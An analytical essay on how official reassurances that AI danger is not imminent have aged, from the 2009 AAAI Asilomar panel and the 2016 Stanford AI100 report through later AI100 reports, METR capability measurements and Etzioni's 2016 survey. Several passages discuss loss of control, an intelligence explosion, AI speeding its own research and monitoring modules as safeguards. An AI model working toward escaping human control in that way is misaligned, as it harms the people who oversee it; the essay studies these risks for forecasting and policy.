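# Official reassurances that AI danger is not imminent, and how they have aged

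## What a time-limited reassurance says and how to judge it later

A time-limited reassurance is a statement that a danger need not worry us, with a word or number that limits the claim in time. Expert panels, governments and companies have made many such statements about artificial intelligence (AI) since 2009. In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts published the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which plans to convene a new panel about every five years for a century. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) included the widely reported statement that the panel had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

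That sentence includes an event, a probability, a window of time, a body of evidence and, for most readers, a piece of advice. The panel specified only the event, a threat to humankind, which means human extinction or something near it. An AI system that killed ten thousand people would not make the sentence false. The panel also claimed only that nobody had reason, in 2016, to fear a catastrophe soon, not that none would happen.

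The panel gave no probability. "No cause for concern" can still allow for a small risk, and how small it must be depends on the stakes. Nearly anyone would be troubled by a 1% chance of human extinction, so the sentence seems to imply a probability well below that for whatever period "imminent" covers.

It is unclear what period "imminent" covers in *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016). In ordinary speech the word means days or weeks. In the next sentence, however, the panel added that nobody was likely to develop machines with lasting goals of their own "in the near future", which sounds more like years. Grosz and Stone, who chaired the study's standing committee and the panel, write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the panel was told to look ahead fifteen years. A reader could therefore put the end of the period in late 2016, around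 2020 or in 2030, with some justification for each.

The evidence was the panel's own judgment, which its members worked out in online brainstorming sessions and a day of joint drafting. The sentence contains no advice, but readers drew some from it. Digital Trends, in *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, suggested that we could all "take a breath and forget about robot attacks", at least for a while. On wages and wealth, the panel was careful to make the point that an effect can be years off and still need attention now. Stanford News, in *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, quoted its view that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the fruits of an AI-dominated economy. The panel's sentence about survival did not include a similar caution.

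### Hedges with and without an end date

"Imminent", "near future" and "foreseeable future" have no end date, so a reassurance that uses them is almost impossible to prove wrong. If disaster had struck in 2017, critics of the Stanford panel's 2016 statement would have had a case. If it had struck in 2024, a defender could have replied that eight years is not "imminent", and by 2035 hardly anyone would think the statement relevant. Each year without a disaster seems to confirm such a statement, even though only an almost immediate disaster could count against it.

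Repetition makes the problem worse, because a series of reassurances can be mostly correct and still useless. Suppose a committee announces every January, from 2016 on, that no catastrophe is imminent, meaning none will happen within the year. If one happens in December 2035, nineteen of the twenty announcements will have been correct, but the committee will never have warned anyone about it.

A reassurance with an end date can be judged once that date passes. Anyone can mark "No such event before the end of 2029" right or wrong on the first day of 2030. If the forecaster attaches a probability, a single outcome is weaker evidence about the forecast, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. The fair check is then calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Of fifty events given a 10% chance, about five should happen.

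Other statements cover current systems only. The Stanford panel made one when it noted that no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals yet existed. Such a claim is often the easiest to support, since people can test the systems in question. It also goes out of date fastest, because it covers only the models its author examined and developers now release new ones every few months. A reader who takes "today's AI is not dangerous" to mean "AI is not dangerous" is applying the claim to future systems, which it did not cover.

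### Why "not soon" can be true of a serious risk

Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, h, of happening in each year, provided it has not happened already. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − h. The chance of getting through T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, or (1 − h)^T. What remains is the chance that the catastrophe arrives at some point within T years:

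1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose, for illustration, that h, the annual chance of the catastrophe, is 2%. The chance that it happens is then about 6% within 3 years, 18% within 10 and 33% within 20, and it passes one half in the thirty-fifth year. An official could therefore truthfully say that the catastrophe will probably not come in the next three, ten or even thirty years. That statement would leave out the one-in-three chance that it comes within twenty years, a risk few governments would knowingly accept.

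The yearly chance can also change over time, in which case the formula becomes 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T), with a separate h for each year. If h starts at 0.5% and doubles every two years, the chance within three years is only 2%, a third of what it was with a constant h. The chance within ten years is 27%, one and a half times what it was with a constant h. The growing danger therefore looks smaller than the constant one if we consider only the first three years.

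There are reasons to take seriously the possibility that h, the yearly chance of disaster, is growing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the pace of progress inside the AI company Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. No known formula converts capability into a yearly chance of disaster, and better safeguards could lower that chance. But anyone who assumes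 h is the same as last year should state that assumption.

### Putting words to probabilities

British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, to give numerical ranges to vague words about likelihood. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the scale in the early 2000s, and the whole UK government assessment community now uses an updated form. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. The left and middle columns below show its terms and ranges, and the right-hand column applies them to the imaginary danger of 2% a year.

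| Term | Probability | Window in which a danger of 2% a year fits the term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 1–2 years |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 6–11 years |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 15–21 years |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 26–34 years |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | 40–68 years |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | 80–113 years |
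| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 149 years or more |

The ranges have gaps between them, and the 6% chance within three years falls in the gap just above "remote chance". Analysts use words rather than numbers alone because most of their judgments aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. People differ widely in how they interpret such words, so the scale's designers used academic research to keep the terms close to an average reader's understanding.

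The yardstick can't include "imminent" because its terms describe how likely something is, not when it will happen. As the right-hand column shows, a speaker who is free to choose the time window can apply any of the seven terms to the same danger, so a usable statement needs both a term and an end date.

Under the guidance, analysts should also rate their confidence separately as high, moderate or low. The rating reflects how good the information is, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Two teams might both call an event "highly unlikely", one based on decades of accident records and the other on an afternoon's discussion. The confidence rating lets a reader distinguish the two judgments and see which is more likely to change.

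### Truth, advice and upkeep

Someone judging an old reassurance can ask whether it was true for the period it covered, whether the advice people drew from it was sound, and whether its author revised it when the evidence changed. The answers can differ, so each question needs to be considered separately.

No AI catastrophe of the kind the Stanford panel denied has happened in 2016 or since, so the panel's sentence has held up so far on every reading of its time window. But even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 2%, a decade without one would be 82% likely, so ten quiet years can hardly distinguish a 2% yearly risk from no risk at all. They do count against much higher estimates, because at 20% a year the chance of a quiet decade would be only about one in nine.

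Whether the advice was sound depends on lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare for a danger after deciding to do so. If preparation takes ten years and the danger has a 2% chance of arriving each year, someone who starts today faces an 18% chance that it arrives before the work is done. Someone who hears "not within three years", waits three years and then starts faces a 23% chance, counted from today. The decision should depend on the chance that the danger arrives within the lead time, which a reassurance about a shorter period does not provide. If preparation takes only six months, "not within three years" may be a good reason to do something else first.

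The intelligence profession also offers a precedent for keeping such statements up to date. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should state whether a key judgment agrees with or departs from earlier published ones and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would alter their uncertainty. An author who names such indicators in advance tells readers when to stop relying on the reassurance. A reassurance becomes misleading if its author leaves it standing for years while the underlying facts change.

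### How far AI capabilities have moved

Many reassurances about AI rest at least partly on what the systems of the day could not do. Growth in capability removes that basis for reassurance, though it does not prove danger. Two measures give an idea of how quickly the basis disappears.

One measure is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, then estimated the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A one-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person an hour, however long the model takes. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about one hour. METR's updated results for public models appeared in November 2026 in *AI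 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the leading public models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update, used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for such uncertainty and found that horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%. A tenfold rise in the horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going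 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The other measure is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% for the model of that name. The first and last scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected twelve problems and dropped seven in between. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had seen 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, which might suggest an unfair advantage, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen, compared with 25% of the others.

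Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Models had solved every one of them within fourteen months.

Models do less well on work without a checkable answer. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use, though the best model's rating had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own office tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. So a good part of a 2024 claim that AI lacked judgment might still hold, but a claim from that year that AI could not manage a day's programming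 would not.

A forecaster can publicly revise a prediction within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, up from about 5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, but warned that the new model's time horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The time horizon of roughly 40 hours reported in November is at the upper end of the January range, although the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks by then. Because Cotra had given numbers and a date, readers could check both the forecast and the revision against what followed.

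## AI researchers' own assessments, 2009 to 2026

Cotra went back on a published forecast after seven weeks, but panels of AI researchers have changed their positions more slowly. The longest series of such panels began in 2008, when Eric Horvitz asked a group of colleagues to consider where their research might lead. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's oldest scientific society. The response encouraged him to design Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, or AI100, whose panels reported in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Several people served on more than one panel, so the reports give some idea of how one professional community changed its public position over seventeen years.

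### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, chaired the AAAI panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members, including the chairs, talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met at Asilomar, California, on February 21 and 22, 2009. AAAI had asked them to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including machines that equal or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to fears that people might lose control of such machines.

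One of those fears goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "intelligence explosion". If computers can design computers more intelligent than themselves, the new ones can design better ones still, and the process might soon leave people far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later called the same prospect a "singularity".

In August 2009, the interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Unlike the Stanford panel's 2016 sentence, this statement doesn't mention timing. The AAAI panel seems to have thought these outcomes unlikely at any date, which is a stronger claim than "not imminent", but it gave no probability either.

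The chairs gave no estimate of when machines might reach human-level ability or how long researchers would need to prepare, which is odd because timing was part of the panel's task. AAAI lists a focus group on "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", under the computer scientist Milind Tambe. In the interim report, what appears to be the same group is called the "Subgroup on Shorter-Term Challenges", and its findings cover privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminal misuse.

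They were calm mainly because AI was progressing gradually. They chose Asilomar partly for its symbolism, since molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new way of modifying genetic material. But Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced fast-moving developments and had recently halted some of their own research. AI had instead shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs did notice that companies were putting AI into use faster and that toolkits were spreading to developers outside the research community. But some panelists thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts worried by a book and a forthcoming film about the singularity.

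In 2009, decades of slow progress were probably the best evidence anyone had. That evidence supports a forecast only as long as the causes of the slowness persist. The interim report does not explain what was holding AI back, so readers could not tell when its reassurance no longer held.

The panel's advice on public communication went further than its evidence allowed. The focus group on control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and redirecting attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Yet some panelists had asked for research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the chairs expected technical work to improve understanding of how likely one was. Researchers who still needed to define an event and study its likelihood were in a weak position to assure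 the public that it was unlikely. Under British intelligence guidance, they would have had to give a separate confidence rating, which could hardly have been high given the research they said was still needed.

Other parts of the advice have aged well. Panelists agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also discussed software that appears to care about its users but has no such feelings, and suggested involving psychologists and ethicists early.

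The panel reasoned differently in its advice on computer crime. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI for malicious software, but they found it easy to imagine viruses and worms that could learn about their victims and act in secret. Panelists favoured investment in defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The panel only partly applied this principle of preparing for dangers before they appear to loss of control. It called for research on verification, but it also advised scientists to spread the word that they were comfortable.

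Press headlines made a largely comfortable panel sound frightened, the opposite of what happened to the Stanford panel seven years later. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a New York Times article of July 25, 2009, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". New Scientist followed two days later with "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" Both articles appeared before the date on the interim report.

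The chairs had hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report of 1975. In August 2009 they said the final version was still to come. AAAI's page on the study links to the interim report and slides from a conference briefing that year, but not to a final report. The main public record of what 25 experts concluded is therefore still a few pages by the two chairs.

### How opinion changed within five years

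In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated lecture slides, Selman wrote that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". Researchers found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, around 2014, "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed their minds, according to the slides, and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

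The main cause was progress in machine perception. For half a century, researchers had written programs for planning, reasoning and decision-making, assuming that something else would supply the information from cameras and microphones, but nothing did so reliably. Selman's example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005 that was in effect blind. Once systems began to see and hear, engineers could connect them to decades of work on planning and reasoning, which made many older techniques more useful at once.

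Perception improved because of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that researchers had not anticipated the advance and that many had moved away from neural networks. In hindsight, this weakens the 2009 panel's reassurance. Its members knew the field as well as anyone, but much of the field had given up on the technique that changed the pace of progress.

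Selman still saw large gaps, such as common sense. One slide uses the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." People know at once that "it" is the table, since a foam ball would bounce off, but software of the time often couldn't tell. Chatbots now handle such sentences routinely, closing another gap that a cautious researcher could have cited in 2014.

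In the slides, Selman also returned to the comparison with recombinant DNA. The chairs had used it in 2009 to argue that AI was less urgent, but Selman used it to argue that AI was harder to contain. The biologists could reduce the danger with physical safety measures and a ban on certain experiments. Selman thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition, which already existed. More researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but there was no consensus on what to do about it. Selman suggested building in safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor a system as it runs.

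The skepticism in the 2009 statement has held up so far, since no intelligence explosion has happened and people have not lost control of AI systems on a large scale. It looks less secure than it did, though, because METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. This is not an intelligence explosion, but it concerns the first step of the process Good described, in which machines help to build better machines.

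The panel's advice on verification and computer crime was right, but it was probably wrong to recommend reassuring people. By Selman's account, researchers five years later took the prospect of human-level AI more seriously but had not agreed on a response, which they could have used those years to work out. The panel did worst at keeping its assessment up to date. Selman deserves credit for saying openly what had changed and why, but did so in a lecture that the AAAI page hosting the 2009 report doesn't link to. If the chairs had written in 2009 that they were comfortable partly because machines could not yet see or hear, readers could have noticed when that stopped being true.

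### The 2016 report on city life

AI100 started in December 2014, around the time of the change that Selman described. Grosz and Stone write that its organisers expected to have several years to choose a topic and find a panel, but within months AI was attracting so much public interest that they shortened the schedule. The organisers asked the seventeen panel members to focus on daily life in cities, mainly in North America, and to identify advances that AI might make over fifteen years, the effects on city residents, and the research and laws needed to get good results. The organisers later accepted criticism that the panel should have been more varied in field and geography.

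The panel chose eight areas: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, public safety, poor communities, employment and entertainment. For each, it looked back fifteen years and ahead fifteen. It concentrated on specialised systems because it regarded general intelligence as much further off. It did not cover military uses. Grosz and Stone add that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people close to the technology.

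The best-known sentence in *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* was about something the panel had not set out to study. The panel examined robot vacuum cleaners, school software and predictive policing, and had good grounds for its opinions on those subjects. Its statement about the survival of humankind may have been reasonable, but it was an aside by knowledgeable people rather than a finding of their research, and few readers of the summary would have known that.

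Five of the 2016 panel's seventeen members, Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe, had also belonged to the 2009 AAAI panel. So had Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee overseeing the 2016 study. The overlap was not improper, and the other twelve members brought knowledge of law, economics and policy as well as AI. But it means that the two panels' assessments of AI danger were not fully independent.

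### What the two sentences claimed

The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its reason was that no machines "with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed", and that nobody was likely to develop them "in the near future". The panel seems to have assumed that AI becomes a threat to humankind when it has lasting aims of its own.

This reasoning covers only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. A system with no aims of its own can still help a person who wants to do great harm, as the AAAI panel had recognised in its discussion of malicious software. It can also fail in a weapon or in something else on which many lives depend. The 2016 panel could say little about weapons because it had left out military uses. Its reason was therefore too narrow to support a conclusion about all threats to humankind, although this does not show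 that AI was an imminent threat in 2016.

The second sentence improves on the first by naming something that people could in principle look for, a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals. That makes it close to a warning indicator, but the panel's wording leaves open how anyone would recognise such a machine. By late 2026, the leading public models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. People still assigned the tasks, so a defender of the claim can say that the goals were not the machine's own. A critic can reply that a system which pursues an aim through days' worth of work has a long-term goal in the sense that matters for safety. The claim was true when the panel made it and remained true for any ordinary reading of "near future". Whether it is still true depends on how a self-sustaining long-term goal is defined.

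### How the press and other experts responded

MIT Technology Review covered the report on the day of its release, September 1, 2016. Georgia Tech's news listing *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016) links to the original article, which gotcha! reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Other outlets, including ScienceAlert, also led with the good news about survival. The outlets had to interpret "imminent" for themselves and did so differently.

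| Outlet | How it presented the finding | Period a reader might infer |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, reposted by gotcha! | Slim odds that AI will enslave or eliminate humankind "within the next decade or so" | Until about 2026 |
| Digital Trends | The "next generation of robots" won't try to kill us | Until the robots after those |
| ScienceAlert | "No evidence" of an imminent threat; AI cannot plot world domination "for now, at least" | The present |

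MIT Technology Review's version is the easiest to check because it set a period of ten years. That period ended in September 2026 without AI enslaving or eliminating anyone, so the forecast came true, as far as one can judge from a single outcome. The time limit was helpful to readers, but the reporter had added it to a sentence that had no date. ScienceAlert's "no evidence" changes the meaning more, because it suggests that the panel had looked for signs of danger and found none, when it had been studying life in cities. Digital Trends took the quotation from Fast Company, and its wording differs slightly from the panel's.

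In the MIT Technology Review article, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, found the report a refreshing change from "the so-called experts of doom". Etzioni, a panel member who surveyed fellow researchers about superintelligence that same year, said that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". That was a fair complaint about some of the coverage at the time, but it is less convincing as an argument about the long term. Nobody had data on how machines that did not exist would behave, and that was as much a problem for people who felt sure such machines would be safe.

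Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had announced a new research centre on AI safety that week. He explicitly agreed with the sentence about an imminent threat. He objected that the report, by dismissing people with long-term concerns, implied "that there is no long-term risk". Saying that a threat is not imminent leaves open whether it will arise later, but ridiculing people who worry about it may discourage readers from asking.

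Russell objected to the treatment of people with long-term concerns as well as to the sentence saying that danger was not imminent. Grosz and Stone confirm that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too pessimistic. The panel's defenders could say that "not imminent" doesn't mean "never", so Russell was objecting to a claim the panel never made. But a reader who relied on the report would have learned that experts saw no imminent danger and little about why some other experts were worried about a later one.

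Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who led the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival, welcomed what the panel had written about AI's benefits but thought it had been too quick to dismiss the dangers of unforeseen technological shifts. The field had just been through such a shift, since according to Selman, researchers had not anticipated the success of deep learning.

Tegmark also disputed a claim that superhuman robots are "probably impossible", which some AI researchers considered too pessimistic about the technology. As Tegmark presents it, that claim has no time limit, so this passage is hard to reconcile with defenses of the 2016 report that rely on the word "imminent". If superhuman machines are probably impossible, the danger is not just distant but mostly imaginary, and Russell's reading of the report's message looks about right.

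### The case for the 2016 sentence

The simplest defence of the 2016 sentence is that it was true. AI did not threaten humankind in 2016 or in the years just after, and even Russell, the panel's most prominent critic in the coverage, agreed at the time. The panel also wanted to give the public a more realistic picture of AI. Films and news stories had encouraged people to think of it as a race of hostile robots, and the panel was right to tell them not to expect an attack.

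The panel also feared that misunderstandings about AI would turn people against technologies that could benefit everyone. "Poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation would be a tragic mistake", it wrote. Although it saw no imminent danger, it called for more public and private money for research on AI's effects on society, more technical expertise at every level of government, and the right of independent experts and journalists to take apart and examine AI systems. It described debate about how to steer AI as an "urgent and vital need".

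This is a good defence of the assurance's truth, and it answers some of the criticism of it as advice. But the panel's urgent advice concerned fairness, privacy, jobs and the reliability of particular applications. On danger to humankind, the panel reassured readers without advising them on preparation. An official who reasonably inferred in 2016 that such preparation could wait a decade would be starting it now. Whether that delay did harm depends on how long the preparation takes, a question the panel could have raised without changing its assurance.

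The defence is also hard to reconcile with the panel's willingness to plan early for effects on employment. The panel predicted that AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, but still suggested that society consider new safety nets for displaced workers. Russell would have had little to object to if the panel had treated risks to human survival the same way.

### General-purpose AI as science fiction

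In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that officials and teachers had found the report useful. The prime minister of Finland invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017, and university courses used the report. It also helped shape a series of White House workshops and the reports that came out of them. Grosz and Stone's list of the report's important messages does not include the imminent-threat sentence, which had attracted much of the press coverage.

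They did make a related claim, that AI built for particular purposes was technically very different from a "general purpose AI" that could be put into any device to make it more intelligent. The general kind, they wrote, "remains science fiction". For example, a system able to drive a car cannot fold laundry. The two tasks make different demands on reasoning and at the time required different algorithms, but people can do both, so they tend to assume that a machine that manages one difficult task will soon manage others.

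This accurately described AI in December 2018, and the warning about laundry was good advice. A program that could beat the world champion at a board game could do nothing else. The 2016 panel had made the same point about the systems of its day: "Each application requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction."

The statement held up for only a few years. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) quotes Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, chair of the latest AI100 panel, as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The two statements don't describe quite the same thing, since a chatbot still can't do physical tasks such as folding laundry. But one model can now write software, work on mathematics and draft a letter, without years of separate construction for each task.

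Grosz and Stone recount that the 2016 panel credited recent progress to large amounts of data, cloud computing, better hardware and deep neural networks. According to the 2026 panel, the main advances of the past five years came from using ever more computing power and data. The 2016 panel had therefore already identified the ingredients of general-purpose AI, but as reasons why specialised systems were improving. The researchers did not foresee how far larger quantities of the same ingredients would go, or that the supposedly enormous gap between specialised and general AI would turn out to be, in good part, a difference of scale.

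"Science fiction" is a poor label for a future risk because, like "imminent", it is vague. It conveys that an idea is unrealistic without giving a probability or naming what would make it realistic. Horvitz and Selman had also contrasted science fiction with sober research, noting that novelists and futurists tend to dwell on radical outcomes. That is true of novelists, but it has no bearing on how soon an engineer might build something that first appeared in a novel.

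### The 2021 report

The next AI100 panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, also had seventeen members. Only Julie Shah had served on the 2016 panel, and only Craig Boutilier on the AAAI panel of 2009. The new panel answered fourteen questions rather than choosing a subject such as city life. The questions covered AI's major risks and dangers, its effects on society and the future of the field. They were set by the committee that supervised the study, which Stone now chaired.

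The 2021 successor panel's assignment included danger, which corrected an important weakness of the 2016 report. The panel was also more worried. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, 2022) gives as its main conclusion that AI has made a "major leap from the lab to people's lives", which makes it more urgent to understand its potential negative effects. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman had contrasted AI with a field that needed urgent action.

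The abstract gives no probability or date for a catastrophe and mentions no imminent threat to humankind. Its urgency concerns AI systems already in use, not machines that might one day escape control. The abstract neither repeats nor withdraws the 2016 reassurance. The report's main conclusion was sound in September 2021. Littman and colleagues posted the report again in October 2022, about a month before the release of ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to a mass public.

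### The 2026 report

The third AI100 report, written by a panel of twelve under Wooldridge, came out on November 10, 2026. Panel member Toby Walsh had also served on the 2021 panel. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve main findings. One is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that known ethical problems need more attention. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a page from the institute that hosts the study, advertises the report as being about a technology that has "outrun both expectations and governance".

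In 2018, two leading figures in AI100 called general-purpose AI science fiction. Eight years later, a panel from the same project described emerging risks that people had wrongly considered science fiction. But "emerging" is about as vague as "imminent". It could mean a laboratory result, a few small incidents or a growing chance of catastrophe, and the finding as listed doesn't specify which risks the panel meant or how large they are. If nothing terrible happens by 2031, a defender could still say that the risks were only emerging, which makes the finding as hard to prove wrong as a vague reassurance.

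Two other, more specific findings concern areas that played little or no part in the 2016 panel's reasoning about threats. Cybersecurity has become a major area of risk, and Constantin reports that the later panel observed that AI systems have found serious flaws in code. This is close to what the AAAI panel imagined in 2009, when it recommended research on defences before any such attack had occurred. Military AI, which the 2016 panel left out for lack of scope, has become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Neither development amounts to a threat to humankind, so the 2016 sentence still stands. But both can happen without a machine that has long-term goals of its own, which shows how much the 2016 panel's stated reason for that sentence left out.

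The 2026 panel found that the approach behind recent progress is running short of new high-quality data and becoming too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Even so, progress may not slow soon. METR's work that autumn found faster progress inside Anthropic, and the panel's last finding was that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise us just as much.

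In that finding, the panel admits that "few people predicted where AI would be today, even five years ago". It says AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, all of which people had believed to be beyond its reach. If experts generally failed to foresee five years of progress, their statements about the "near future", including every earlier one in this series, cannot support much confidence beyond a year or two. This doesn't show that experts will always underestimate the pace of progress, but most of the surprises that panelists reported in this series were about progress being faster than expected.

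The panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". No earlier statement in the series included so clear a warning, and it should discourage people from quoting the report in 2030 as if it were new. But the warning has limited use because it doesn't distinguish findings that will last for years, such as the one that the public has had little say in how companies develop AI, from those that could change within months, such as the observation that AI "is not yet paying its way". A short list of events that would overturn particular findings would have helped readers tell them apart.

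None of the twelve findings retracts, revises or mentions the 2016 sentence. The finding about science fiction departs from the earlier reassurance, but readers have to compare the two to notice. British intelligence analysts, by contrast, are supposed to state whether a key judgment departs from an earlier one. AI100 has a better system than most for keeping its reassurances up to date, because its panels reassess the field every few years. But according to Smith, the 2026 panel compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. Under that system, the 2016 wording was due for review in 2021, and if one panel passes over a sentence, the next is not required to review it.

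Five years is also a long time between reviews when METR's time horizon can grow about fortyfold in twenty months, and the next full panel is due to report in about 2031. In 2018, Grosz and Stone described the AI Index as a partial remedy. It is a yearly publication that tracks activity in the field, technical progress and effects on society. Readers could use it to see each year whether the facts behind an old reassurance had changed.

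## The 2016 survey that put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon

On September 20, 2016, nineteen days after the Stanford panel's report came out, panel member Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He used survey figures to support a reassurance similar to the panel's. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle at the time and had also served on the 2009 AAAI panel.

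Etzioni was replying to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the danger of machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom had cited surveys of when researchers expected human-level AI, and Etzioni reasonably asked whether the people who answered them were typical. Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 people who answered a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013 came from a conference on general AI, whose participants tended to expect human-level AI early. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in the field.

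### One question, four possible answers

According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for a long record of significant work in AI. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied. Walsh names Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them.

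| Answer | Share | People | Period, counted from March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | Until March 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | After March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | None |

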